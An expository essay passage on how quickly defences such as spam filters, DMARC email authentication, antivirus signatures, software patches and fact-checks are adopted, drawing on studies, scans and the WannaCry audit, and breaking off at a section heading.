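*Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports that Graham's spam filter missed four of the roughly 1,750 spam messages he received in the month to 10 January 2003. The filter had wrongly flagged five of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, though Graham thought the sample was too small to trust that rate.

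### Why a published idea waited four years

Two groups of researchers, one of them at Microsoft, had presented Bayesian spam filters at a conference in 1998. The better filter caught 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose about four a week, compared with about one a month at Graham's rate. Graham suggested several reasons for the difference, including that the 1998 researchers had trained their filter on only 160 spam messages and 466 others, and had ignored the routing information, which contains some of the best clues.

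Counting from Canter and Siegel, this defence took about eight years to arrive, and its main idea was in print for the last four. Neither slow purchasing nor misplaced incentives explains those four years very well. In an interview with Haskins (2004), Graham said that the early filters worked so poorly that people concluded filtering was not viable. A weak first version may therefore delay a defence longer than having no version.

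Once a good spam filter existed, it at first spread much as an attack tool does, quickly and from one enthusiast to another. Graham had written the original partly to try out a new programming language. In February 2003, six months after his essay, a post on the nettime mailing list reported that programmers had already written many filters based on it. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* describes installing a free Bayesian filter called POPFile, which reached 95% accuracy within a day and nearly 99% within two months. Installing it required no one's permission, and it would have worked equally well if nobody else had installed a filter.

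### Filtering moves to the mailbox providers

Most people never installed a spam filter, because their mail provider filtered for them. In 2005 the FTC measured how well this worked. Its staff opened 150 new email accounts, 50 at a provider with no filter and 50 at each of two providers that filtered. They posted the addresses in sets of three, one from each provider, on 50 websites, message boards, chat rooms and similar places. According to ASIS's *Web Sites Provide Rich Harvest for Spammers*, they made the text the same colour as the page, so that only the programs spammers use to collect addresses would find it. Each set of three should have attracted roughly the same amount of spam, so comparing the filtered accounts with the unfiltered ones shows how much the filters stopped.

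The FTC repeated the test in 2007. The table gives the spam that reached the 50 inboxes at each provider, with the share blocked in brackets. Each column may refer to different companies in the two years.

| Test | No filter | First filtering provider | Second filtering provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, after two weeks | 2,129 | 469 (78%) | 95 (96%) |
| 2005, after five weeks | 8,885 | 1,208 (86%) | 422 (95%) |
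| 2007, after two weeks | 718 | 55 (92%) | 231 (68%) |
| 2007, after five weeks | 3,045 | 202 (93%) | 664 (78%) |

The weaker filter improved during both tests. In 2005 it blocked 78% of spam in the first two weeks and 89% in the next three, and in 2007 it blocked 68% and then 81%. The provider may have been learning to recognise new campaigns, or the later spam may have been easier to catch. The FTC warned that the 2007 results could not be generalised to other providers. A customer of the weaker provider received more than three times as much spam as a customer of the other. The test counted only spam, so it did not measure how much legitimate mail the filters lost.

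A speaker at the FTC's 2007 workshop reported that 71% of email users relied on a filter from their provider or employer, up from 65% two years earlier. In a survey, only one in five consumers still considered spam a problem for them.

Large providers had a strong advantage in stopping spam, and Reiley and Rao (2012) argue in *The Economics of Spam* that this economy of scale helped to concentrate email in a few companies. The workshop heard that AOL and Yahoo gave users a button for reporting spam, and that each report could improve the filter for every other customer. It also heard that one company had analysed 750 million addresses that were sending mail and judged 450 million of them to be probable bots. A mail server for a small office handles far too few messages for that kind of analysis.

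Graham had hoped each user would have a separate filter, trained on that person's own mail. If everybody has the same filter, a spammer can get a copy or open an account and adjust a message until it gets through. Individual filters would make that testing very slow. The big providers gave up some of this protection by sharing filters across users, but they can see a new campaign arriving in thousands of mailboxes at once and change the filter for all their customers the same day.

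Spam persisted despite filters, though Graham had hoped they would block enough of it to make it unprofitable, so that spammers would give up. Graham also put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million messages, against 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalogue, so spammers were already making money from very few responses. If filters stop 95% of messages, a spammer can keep the same income by sending twenty times as many at little extra cost, and people without a filter then receive more spam. Spam made up 80% to 90% of all email in the years before 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013), and the share did not seem to be falling until 2012.

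Reiley and Rao estimated that spam cost about $20 billion a year. The article's abstract describes this as the cost to American firms and consumers, but a passage quoted in the New Statesman gives it as a worldwide total. The estimate includes wasted time, lost messages, filtering services and servers with more than five times the capacity that legitimate mail would need. They put the loss to society at $100 for every $1 that spammers make, which implies that spammers made about $200 million. That ratio is at least 100 times their figure for car pollution and three times their figure for car theft. Part of the $20 billion is spending on defence, which mailbox providers were willing to pay for because the complaints came from their own customers.

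### What sender authentication does

A content filter has difficulty detecting a well-made forgery. If a criminal copies a bank's real message and changes one link, nearly all the text is legitimate, so the receiving server needs to verify whether the bank sent it.

This is harder than it sounds because each email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use one, the envelope address, to pass the message along, and the reader sees the other in the "From" line. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, in *From Matrix to Metrics*, describe three mechanisms that deal with this:

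- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. The receiving server compares the message's origin with the list for the envelope address. It doesn't look at the "From" line, so a criminal can pass the check by using a domain of their own on the envelope and the bank's in the "From" line.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to each outgoing message, so that the receiving server can detect changes to the signed parts. A missing signature proves little, because many honest senders don't sign.
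- DMARC ties the two to the address that people see. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the "From" line. The owner of the domain also publishes a policy on what other servers should do with messages that fail.

A domain owner can choose one of three DMARC policies for messages that fail the check. Under "none", the policy does not affect delivery. Under "quarantine", the owner asks receiving servers to treat the message as suspicious, which normally sends it to the spam folder. Under "reject", the owner asks them to refuse it, so the recipient never sees it. The owner can also get regular reports on which servers are sending mail in the domain's name. This makes "none" useful as a trial period for finding and fixing legitimate senders that fail the check, such as a forgotten newsletter service.

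These policies are requests that a receiving organisation can weigh when it decides what to do with a message, according to the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, published this version in May 2026. The Rejected Folder's *New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters* points out that it was the first DMARC specification with the IETF's formal endorsement, since the 2015 version was informational. The new version forbids servers to refuse a message only because its domain has a "reject" policy. DMARC also doesn't stop lookalike domains, because a criminal who registers a domain one letter different from a bank's can publish a correct policy for it.

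### How the choice of domains changes the figure

In 2004 the FTC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology held a two-day meeting to encourage email authentication, and more than 300 people came. In 2007 a Microsoft speaker told the FTC's workshop that about half of all legitimate email was authenticated in some way. That figure counts messages, many of which come from a few large senders. Another speaker said that among 1.5 million non-spamming senders, 27% were using Sender ID, Microsoft's version of the SPF check, and 13% had set up their records wrongly. Some had published a record that allowed anyone to send mail in their name.

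The pre-2019 studies that Länge and colleagues review found DMARC adoption below 5%. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found a DMARC policy on 22.6% of the million most popular domains in May 2023. Two years later, Kondo and colleagues, whom Länge and colleagues cite, found one on about half of the top million, with fewer than 20% enforcing it. The bulk-sender rules that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024 drove much of the rise.

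The most recent scan, Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (2026), found that 58.1% of popular domains had a published DMARC policy on 14 August 2026. Of those, 64.0%, or about 37% of all the domains, had policies calling for quarantine or rejection. Chenard runs Palisade, an email authentication company, so a large gap in adoption is good for its business. Other vendors also publish scan results. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers 5.5 million domains, and a PowerDMARC press release (2026) covers a few hundred American ones.

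| Scan | Who ran it | Domains | Publish a policy | Ask for quarantine or rejection (share of all domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lazy Gatekeepers*, May 2023 | Academics | Top 1 million | 22.6% | – |
| *Lazy Gatekeepers*, 2023 | Academics | 12 million | 13.6% | – |
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | Academics | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 25.8% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | Vendor | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% |
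| Chenard, August 2026 | Vendor | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37.2% |
| PowerDMARC, 2026 | Vendor | A few hundred, US | 95.8% | 49.0% (rejection only) |

Some 2026 figures suggest that DMARC is nearly universal and others that it has barely begun, mostly because they cover different sets of domains. Popular domains belong to larger organisations with technical staff, and even within the top 100,000, *The State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026) found much less enforcement further down the ranking. Vendor bias seems a smaller problem for figures on how many domains publish a policy. Länge and colleagues, who work at a German university, found a policy on 58.4% of the top 100,000 in December 2025, and Chenard's figure eight months later was almost the same.

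The two teams' similar results suggest that adoption may have stalled. Adoption in the university scan grew by 2.8 points between April and December 2025, and at that pace it would have passed 61% by August 2026. The apparent halt could be an artefact, because the two teams used different lists and counted failed lookups differently. It could also mean that the burst of adoption after the bulk-sender rules is over.

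Raw counts of DMARC records are even less reliable. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* describes surges of up to millions of new records, and often most of them disappeared over the following quarters. Sometimes a single operator had published one catch-all record that applied to tens of thousands of random-looking names.

Percentages of domains are also a poor measure of how much mail is at risk, since one large bank sends more mail than thousands of hobby sites. But a domain that sends no mail can still appear in a forged "From" line. Protecting it should be easy because there is no legitimate mail to lose. In its scan of 12 million domains, *Lazy Gatekeepers* found that 53.1% of those with an SPF record but no mail server of their own had published a record that allows nobody to send mail for them.

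### Policies that block nothing

In Chenard's scan, 36% of the domains with a DMARC policy had left it at "none", compared with 58% in DMARCguard's much larger sample. Some of this enforcement gap is reasonable, since Länge and colleagues recommend starting at "none" with reports turned on, then moving to "reject" once all legitimate senders pass.

In April 2025, daily scans of the top 100,000 domains found 19,625 with a policy that collected reports without blocking any mail. Eight months later, about 11% of them had moved to consistent quarantine or rejection. At that rate, it would take nearly four years for half of the group to do so. Almost 90% of all the scanned domains kept the same configuration throughout.

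Many domain owners probably never used "none" as a trial. In a 2026 analysis of a million domains for RIPE Labs, Berezin found the same minimal record on 58,064 of them. It sets the policy to "none" and gives no address for reports, so the owner can't learn anything from it. Another 32,682 domains had the same record without the final semicolon. Berezin thinks people copied it to satisfy the bulk-sender rules, which accept "none", and never came back to it. Chenard found that 20.7% of policies gave no address for the main type of report.

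Owners who want to enforce have reason to be cautious, because enforcement can block legitimate mail. If a graduate's old university address forwards mail to a personal account, the forwarded message arrives from a server that isn't on the original sender's list. Mailing lists often change a message slightly, which breaks its signature. Under a "reject" policy, such mail can be lost. DMARCguard found a policy on 84.0% of American university and college domains, but only 18% of those domains were at "reject", which it attributes to alumni forwarding. In the eight months that Länge and colleagues monitored, 73 domains went from full rejection straight back to "none", perhaps after losing wanted mail.

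The new standard accounts for this problem. Check Point's *DMARC Enforcement Policy Guidance* advises that "quarantine" is now generally the right target for domains where people have mailboxes, so some older measurements are too pessimistic. Länge and colleagues set "reject" with reports as the goal for all domains, and only 14.8% had reached it by December 2025, but a company that stops at "quarantine" may be following the standard's recommendation.

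The IETF also removed the option to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages, which let domain owners limit the damage from mistakes. Länge and colleagues note that an attacker could get around partial enforcement by sending more mail.

### Who gains from a sender policy

A spam filter protects the person or company that installs it. But when a small firm moves its DMARC policy from "none" to "reject", it mostly protects its customers and strangers, who no longer receive invoices forged in its name. The firm still gets as much spam as before, and it now risks losing some of its own outgoing mail.

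Suppose the change would save other people $20,000 a year in fraud and save the firm $1,000 in complaints, but finding every service that sends mail for the firm would cost $4,000 in staff time. The firm won't make the change, although the firm and others together would be $17,000 better off in the first year. This is the same kind of externality as in Varian's antivirus example.

If weak incentives explain much of the slow adoption, the firms that lose most from email forged in their name should have moved first, and some did. In October 2007, years before DMARC existed, eBay and PayPal adopted DKIM so that Yahoo could block messages that falsely claimed to come from them. Such messages constantly targeted their customers, and a customer who loses money to a fake PayPal message may well stop using PayPal. Among the 500 largest American companies, 93.8% had a DMARC policy in 2025 and 62.7%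 enforced one, according to figures that DMARCguard cites from another vendor, EasyDMARC. Large companies also have more staff for the work, so this evidence doesn't show whether incentives or budgets led them to adopt it.

The theory of tipping points explains current adoption less well. Sender authentication once had the bootstrapping problem that Ozment and Schechter described, with senders and receivers each waiting for the other. But Google, Yahoo and Microsoft now check for authentication, so a sender who adopts DMARC gets most of the effect at once. Domain owners are still slow to adopt it because of the cost of the work, the fear of losing mail and the fact that others get the benefit. Outside pressure can speed adoption greatly. An order to US federal agencies raised their adoption from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

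A mail provider can't turn on enforcement for everyone, as it did with filters, because each domain's owner sets the policy. After adjusting for popularity, Chenard found a policy on 89.4% of domains that receive their mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those that use Google Workspace. The overall figure was 58.1%. However, about a third of these customers' policies blocked nothing, and Chenard notes that the comparison does not show that the provider caused the difference.

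Two smaller email standards give a rough test of how much a visible benefit to the adopter matters. MTA-STS makes other servers encrypt the mail they send to a domain, which people reading the mail can't see. BIMI puts a company's logo beside its messages in the inbox. BIMI is harder to adopt, because the domain owner must first set a DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject", and Gmail also requires a certificate for the logo. Yet among the 10,000 most visited domains, DMARCguard found BIMI on 7.5% and MTA-STS on 1.8%.

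## Adoption records: antivirus software and patching

Spam filtering reached most people because a few large mail providers ran it for them. For a long time nobody did the same for home computers, so their owners had to find antivirus software, which recognises and stops malicious programs, and install patches for the flaws those programs use. Developers usually produced both defences fairly quickly, and most of the delay came in getting them onto machines and keeping them current.

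Brain, the first widespread virus for IBM-compatible PCs, appeared in 1986 and spread by floppy disk. Programs that removed particular viruses appeared the next year, and companies were soon selling antivirus products. The arrival lag was therefore about a year, compared with about eight for a good spam filter. Floppy disks spread viruses slowly enough to give defenders time, and one good programmer with an infected disk could write a program to remove the virus. But Microsoft did not ship Windows with full antivirus protection already running until Windows 8 in 2012, 26 years after Brain.

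### Why a signature needs a first victim

An antivirus company that relies on signatures must first get a copy of the malicious file, usually from a victim or from a decoy computer that researchers have left exposed. It therefore can't start work on a signature until the attacker has released the file. Its analysts look for a pattern that identifies the file, such as a sequence of bytes, check that ordinary software doesn't contain it, and send it to every customer. The customer's software then compares each new file with its list of patterns.

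Malware can easily evade an antivirus pattern that is very exact. The simplest such pattern is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file, which changes completely if one byte of the file changes. Looser patterns catch more variants but are also more likely to match a harmless program.

Behavioural detection runs a suspicious program in an isolated environment and records what it does, so it doesn't need an earlier copy of the program. In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) describe a program they caught on a University of Michigan network. A user had launched it to generate a serial number for the game Warcraft 3, and the machine's antivirus software had not blocked it. The program copied itself into a folder with Intel's name on it, hid the copy, set up a fake Windows service so that it would start with the computer, and tried to contact its controllers.

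Legitimate programs can also behave suspiciously. On the same network, several detection engines flagged PsExec, a tool for running commands on remote computers, and the researchers had to establish that a known administrator was using it. Another method scores a file by how many other people have it, because new malware is rare at first. A program that a student has just written for a class is also rare, and the Michigan students wrote many of these. Such methods shorten the response lag but make more mistakes, which someone has to sort out.

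### How long new malware went undetected

Oberheide and colleagues measured the response lag in two ways, using 7,220 malicious files that a security company had collected from decoy machines, spam traps and similar sources over the year to November 2007. In the first test, they updated ten antivirus engines the day after collection ended, stopped further updates, and counted how many files of different ages each engine recognised.

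| Engine | Files from the past 3 months | Past month | Past week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 60.8% | 38.8% | 45.2% |
| Average of the ten engines | 73.9% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Kaspersky | 89.2% | 84.0% | 78.5% |
| All ten together | 96.7% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

The average engine recognised 82% of the whole year's files but only 52% of those a day old.

The second test used a year of McAfee's weekly signature updates to find the first one that recognised each file. That update came an average of 48 days after the file was collected, with a median of 40 days. The abstract gives 48 days as the delay for antivirus engines generally, though the figure comes from one product. This may not matter much, since McAfee was fairly typical in the first test. A bigger problem is that the average covers only the 5,147 files McAfee recognised by the end of the year. Including the other 29% would make the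 average delay longer.

A finished signature reaches customers within hours, so nearly all of this time was spent finding and analysing the file. The volume of new malware was already large. A Microsoft survey counted more than 45,000 new variants of three kinds of malware in the second half of 2006, or about 250 a day.

Running ten engines at once closes most of the gap, but it requires many licences and multiplies false alarms. Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files that at least one engine had wrongly flagged. Blocking every file flagged by at least one engine stopped all 12 and caught 97.7% of the malware. Requiring flags from at least four engines stopped none of the 12 and caught 93.9%. Because the 12 files were chosen for having triggered false alarms, the test shows the trade-off but not how often false alarms happen.

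### What people had at home

In 2004 and 2005 the internet provider AOL and the National Cyber Security Alliance (NCSA), a non-profit group, sent technicians to inspect home computers. The inspections made it possible to compare what owners believed was on their computers with what was there. The table combines the second report, the *AOL/NCSA Online Safety Study* (2005), with the 2004 results in ClickZ's *Online Safety*, The Register's *Consumers improving security, but gaps remain* (2005) and CNET's *Survey* (2005).

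| What technicians found | 2004 (329 homes) | 2005 (354 homes) |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software installed | 85% | 83% |
| Antivirus software updated in the past week | 33% | 44% |
| Active virus | 19% | 12% |
| Firewall running | 33% | 78% |
| Firewall properly configured | 28% | 56% |

By 2004 most homes had antivirus software, but more than half of those homes were running an out-of-date version. This resembles the enforcement gap in email authentication, except that out-of-date antivirus software still gives partial protection, because an old signature list stops old viruses but not the newest threats.

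In 2005, 81% of owners said they had antivirus software, and 83% had it. Their reports about updates were less accurate. Among those who said they had protection, 68% claimed to update it at least weekly, or about 55% of all homes, but technicians found 44%. Pew Research Center cites an online survey from July 2004 in which 90% of home users had installed antivirus software and 46% said they always updated it. Surveys that ask only about installation will therefore make coverage look nearly complete.

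If 44% of homes had up-to-date antivirus software, and the average engine recognised 60% of malware from the past week, then only about 26% of home computers would have stopped a new threat. This estimate is rough, because the figures come from different years and engines with older signatures would have caught some of these files, but it is far below the 83% of homes that had the software installed.

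Price probably mattered less than attention. *AOL To Give Away Anti-Virus Service* (Wagner, 2004) reports that AOL had charged $2.95 a month for antivirus scanning, and that about two million of its 23 million users had signed up when it decided to make the service free. Most of the others must have had another antivirus product, since 85% of inspected homes had one. The free service may have helped raise the share of antivirus software that was up to date the following year, but the inspections can't separate its effect from other causes.

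Firewalls, which block unwanted connections from outside, spread much faster than up-to-date antivirus software. The share of homes with a properly configured one doubled in a year, from 28% to 56%. CNET reports that the survey attributed the increase to the firewall that Microsoft had begun to switch on by default in an update to Windows XP. The inspection data only partly support this. Of the homes with a firewall in 2005, 71% had only a hardware one, typically part of the box that connects the house to the internet. Only 11%, or about 9% of all homes, relied on software alone. Much of the increase may be due to the hardware firewalls, which also protect people who never change a setting. Like the Windows firewall, they did not need their owners to maintain them.

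The two samples were small, and people who let a technician examine their computer may be unusual. AOL and the antivirus maker Symantec also had a commercial interest in the subject. The *NCSA-Symantec National Cyber Security Awareness Study* (2008) reported that use of antivirus software had "skyrocketed", which is hard to reconcile with earlier inspections that found it in more than four in five homes.

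### Attacks on flaws that nobody had disclosed

Neither signatures nor patches help much against a zero-day attack, which uses a flaw before the public learns of it. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) estimated how long such attacks last, using records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with Symantec. The records covered about 300 million files and their download dates.

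The researchers started with flaws that were already public and looked up the malware known to exploit each one. They then identified the exact files that Symantec's antivirus software had detected as that malware, and searched the download records for the first appearance of each file. If someone had downloaded a file before the flaw it exploited became public, there had been a zero-day attack.

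They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days. The real durations may be longer, because the download records only began in February 2008. The method also missed most of the 43 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had listed for the same four years, partly because it could not detect attacks that used web pages or documents instead of programs.

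Few people were attacked during the average of 312 days that a flaw went without a defence. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of new malicious files exploiting a flaw rose by as much as 85,000 a day. Many of those files were probably repackaged copies, so attacks on people may have grown less. Still, for most computer owners the dangerous period seems to begin when a flaw becomes public. A patch usually becomes available at the same time, so how fast people install it matters more than how long the flaw was secret.

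### The race between patches and exploits

A patch removes the flaw that a group of attacks uses, so attackers can't get around it by altering a file, as they can with a signature that has to recognise each new attack. In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that spread from server to server without human help, infected hundreds of thousands of machines through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier.

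Code Red was not an exception. *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, including web browsers, Adobe Reader and Microsoft Word. It used five years of Symantec's data on 8.4 million computers to track which version of each program was installed, and estimated how the share of vulnerable machines shrank after each patch.

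Software companies released patches promptly, and for 77% of the flaws, patching began within a week before or after disclosure. Users were slower, taking a median of 45 days to patch half of the vulnerable machines. For the 54 flaws whose first known exploit the researchers could date, the median share of machines patched when that exploit appeared was at most 14%. This is an upper limit because attackers had probably been using some exploits before anyone recorded them.

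People who work with computers patched faster. The table gives the median number of days each group took to patch half its vulnerable machines.

| Group | All programs | Adobe Reader | Flash Player | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security analysts | 18 | 27 | 51 | 13 |
| Software developers | 24 | 68 | 114 | 23 |
| Other professionals | 30 | 103 | 201 | 25 |
| All users | 45 | 188 | 247 | 36 |

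These figures understate the slower groups' delays because they include only flaws that were eventually patched on at least half the machines, which was true of 60% of Flash Player flaws. Exploits appeared a median of 19 days after disclosure, by which time even security analysts had patched only about half their machines.

Knowledge and motivation matter, but the differences between programs are as large as those between people. Users overall took 36 days to patch Firefox, while security analysts took 51 days to patch Flash Player. Some programs updated themselves, while others required the user's approval first. Chrome, which updated silently, was the only one of the ten programs whose patches reached 90% of vulnerable machines for most of its flaws.

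Many computers also had several copies of the same flawed code. A printer's installation disk might add an old version of Adobe Reader so that the owner could read the manual. Half of the people with the Flash plug-in also had Adobe Air, which included its own copy of the Flash code. An owner who patched one copy would reasonably think the flaw was fixed. Nappa and colleagues showed that attackers could still reach the unpatched copy, for example by sending a file that opened in the older program.

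A patch can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. If two programs share the flawed code, attackers can use the first patch to learn how to break into the program that is still unpatched. The study found 80 such flaws, with a median of 11 days between the two patches and a maximum of 118. In April 2011, Adobe patched a flaw in Flash Player six days before it patched the same flaw in Adobe Reader. Attackers later used the flaw in 30% of that year's spear phishing attacks, which are fraudulent messages aimed at particular people. Flash Player users patched fewer than half of their copies during the study.

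### WannaCry and the health service

On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment to unlock them, hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. England's National Health Service suffered badly, though it was not a specific target. In its *Investigation* (2017), the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, examined what had gone wrong.

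Microsoft had issued a patch in March. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install it. Eight weeks after the first alert, WannaCry locked computers at 34 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, many because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

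Most of the infected machines in the health service ran Windows 7, for which the patch was free and available. Early coverage often blamed Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft no longer updated, but XP was running on about 5% of the service's machines. Even without the patch, trusts could have protected themselves by managing their internet-facing firewalls.

The audit suggests instead that nobody had both the knowledge and the authority to act. Local organisations were responsible for their own security. NHS Digital could advise them but could not order them to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had followed NHS Digital's alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The inspections were voluntary, and the agency later concluded that the organisations that took its advice were mostly those that already had fairly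 good security. Trusts generally overestimated their readiness and did not see a computer attack as a danger to patients.

This fits Rogers's account of preventive innovations, and for medical equipment it also fits Anderson's rule about divided responsibility. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in, and hospitals could not install patches themselves because the suppliers controlled the updates. According to NHS England and NHS Digital, the suppliers' support was often poor. When a scanner stopped working, the hospital had to cancel appointments, not the supplier.

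Bad management in general explains less. Inspectors had rated the leadership of 12% of infected trusts as inadequate, compared with 7% of the rest, and the auditors saw no clear relationship between leadership and infection. Size seemed to matter more, since 68% of infected trusts had more staff than the median. Some large trusts had been formed by mergers and ran many versions of Windows at once, and WannaCry spread by itself through the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation.

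Some of these obstacles disappeared within a weekend once the attack began, because a visible threat changed priorities in a way that two alerts in two months had not. On the day the attack began, NHS England and NHS Digital set up the missing check and asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or dealt with the infection. By Sunday evening 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches, though the audit doesn't give the share before the attack. Microsoft also issued a patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting.

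A security researcher found a way to switch WannaCry off on the first evening, which stopped most of the damage. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, and NHS England thinks the attack reached them earlier in the day. Many unpatched trusts elsewhere may have escaped by luck, so the number of victims understates how many were vulnerable.

The attack affected some public bodies more than others. According to an article in a Royal Holloway magazine, every local authority replied to a survey after the attack and none reported an infection, although councils and hospitals are closely connected. The councils were reporting on themselves, but their replies suggest that being a large public institution was not enough to make an organisation a victim.

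### The case for waiting

Institutions have a reasonable argument for not installing every patch on the day it comes out. The Open University, in teaching material about WannaCry, explains that a badly applied patch can make a clinical system unusable, and that many trusts would rather accept a security risk than a clinical one. Dumitraș (2015), one of the researchers behind the study of ten Windows programs, writes that any updating system has two conflicting goals, to close security holes fast and to avoid breaking other software that depends on the program.

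The worst example is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. A faulty update containing new patterns for detecting attacks disabled millions of Windows machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but it had already gone out to customers everywhere. Even those who had chosen to run an older version of the software received it, because the patterns travelled through a separate channel built to keep the response lag short.

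The outage hit far more computers than WannaCry did in 2017. Nobody can count the attacks that earlier updates prevented, so the comparison doesn't show that fast updates do more harm than good. But an administrator who remembers both events has a fair reason to test a patch before installing it.

This invented example concerns how long a hospital should test a patch before installing it. A patch installed on the day of release has a 2% chance of breaking the hospital's systems, which would do 100 units of damage. That chance halves with each week of waiting, as other users find the faults. A successful attack would do 300 units of damage. The chance of such an attack is 0.1% a week for the first three weeks, then 2% a week once an exploit appears.

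| Weeks of waiting | Expected cost of a faulty patch | Expected cost of attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 30.9 | 30.9 |

Testing for two weeks is better than installing immediately here, but waiting eight weeks, the time between NHS Digital's first alert and WannaCry, is nearly 30 times as expensive. The best delay depends mostly on when the exploit arrives. If it appeared on the day of the patch, waiting one week would cost 7, and the hospital should install at once. Faster exploits therefore weaken the case for testing first, which is one reason the shorter exploit times of 2025 and 2026 worry defenders.

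The example also assumes that somebody else installs the patch first. If every hospital waits two weeks for the others to find the faults, nobody finds them. Software companies can solve this by sending an update to a small share of machines first and watching for crashes, which takes hours or days instead of weeks.

### Machines that nobody counts

The large patching studies rely on telemetry, the reports that software sends back to its maker, so they miss machines without reporting software. The two studies based on Symantec's data cover only Windows computers whose owners had installed its products and agreed to share data. Bilge and Dumitras acknowledge that these owners may not represent everyone. The owners had at least thought about security, so computers in general may take longer to patch than the 45 days it took for half the machines studied.

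Other sources miss different machines. Scanning the internet can reveal unpatched servers, but not an old copy of Adobe Reader on a laptop. A software company's update records leave out computers where the owner or an administrator has turned updates off, a practice Nappa and colleagues call common in companies. A website can log which browser versions its visitors use, but not browsers that are installed and never opened.

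Estimates of how quickly software is patched can vary widely with the data source. An earlier study found that 97% of active copies of Chrome moved to a new version within 21 days. In the Symantec data, it took 246 days for 90% of vulnerable copies of Chrome to be patched. The difference came largely from copies that people had installed but hardly used. The 21-day figure is probably more useful for judging the risk from everyday browsing, and the 246-day figure for judging what an attacker could find by looking for forgotten software.

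Hospital scanners, cash machines and factory controllers often run Windows without antivirus software, and are among the hardest machines to patch. The National Audit Office reports that WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, or 1% of the NHS total. The figure excludes equipment that hospitals disconnected to protect it. The government had little central information about what computers NHS trusts owned, so the National Crime Agency had to collect the details from every site when it began its investigation.

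## Adoption records: fact-checking and crowd-written corrections

Each new false claim needs its own correction, whereas a single spam filter or antivirus signature can protect millions of people. Somebody has to find the evidence, write it up and get it to people who may already have read the claim and moved on. Professional fact-checkers do this work, and since 2021 volunteers on social media have also written short corrections that the platform attaches to a post. Response lag matters most for both groups, because a post can reach most of its audience within a day.

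### How a fact-check is made, and how late it comes

Organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact employ trained journalists or subject experts, who pick a claim, trace its source, look for records and people that can confirm or refute it, and write an explanation that readers can check. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) observe in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* that the verdict usually arrives after the claim has gone viral, and that the small number of experts limits how many claims they can check.

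Some false claims can be corrected quickly. During Hurricane Sandy, journalists took less than an hour to correct a rumour that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded, which anyone in the building could have checked. Claims that mix true and false details probably take much longer.

In *Hoaxy*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) estimated how long the sharing of fact-checks usually lags behind the sharing of false stories. From October 2015 to January 2016, they collected tweets that linked to 71 sites known for false stories or to six fact-checking sites. They then found the time shift that best aligned the rises and falls in the two sets of tweet counts. They found a lag of about 13 hours and gave 10 to 20 hours as the typical range.

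This is the delay between two waves of sharing across the whole platform, so it doesn't show how long any particular claim went unanswered. A fact-check may also have been online for hours before people shared it. False stories drew 1.29 million tweets and fact-checks about 155,000, although the researchers tracked far more sites publishing false stories than fact-checking sites. People who shared false stories posted an average of 7.5 tweets sharing them, compared with two for people who shared fact-checks.

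Thirteen hours is a long time on Twitter, now called X. Research cited by Chuai and colleagues found that a typical tweet gets half of its views in about 80 minutes, and that 95% of tweets get practically no views after two days.

False stories may also travel further than true ones. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found in 2018 that, among stories fact-checkers had examined, the false ones set off larger and longer chains of sharing (cited in Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*). But the result depends on who chose the stories. Among posts that volunteers picked for checking during the pilot of X's correction system, the misleading ones got fewer retweets than the accurate ones. Professional fact-checkers may be drawn to falsehoods that are already spreading fast, which would make falsehoods in general seem to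 spread faster than they do.

### Growth and then contraction

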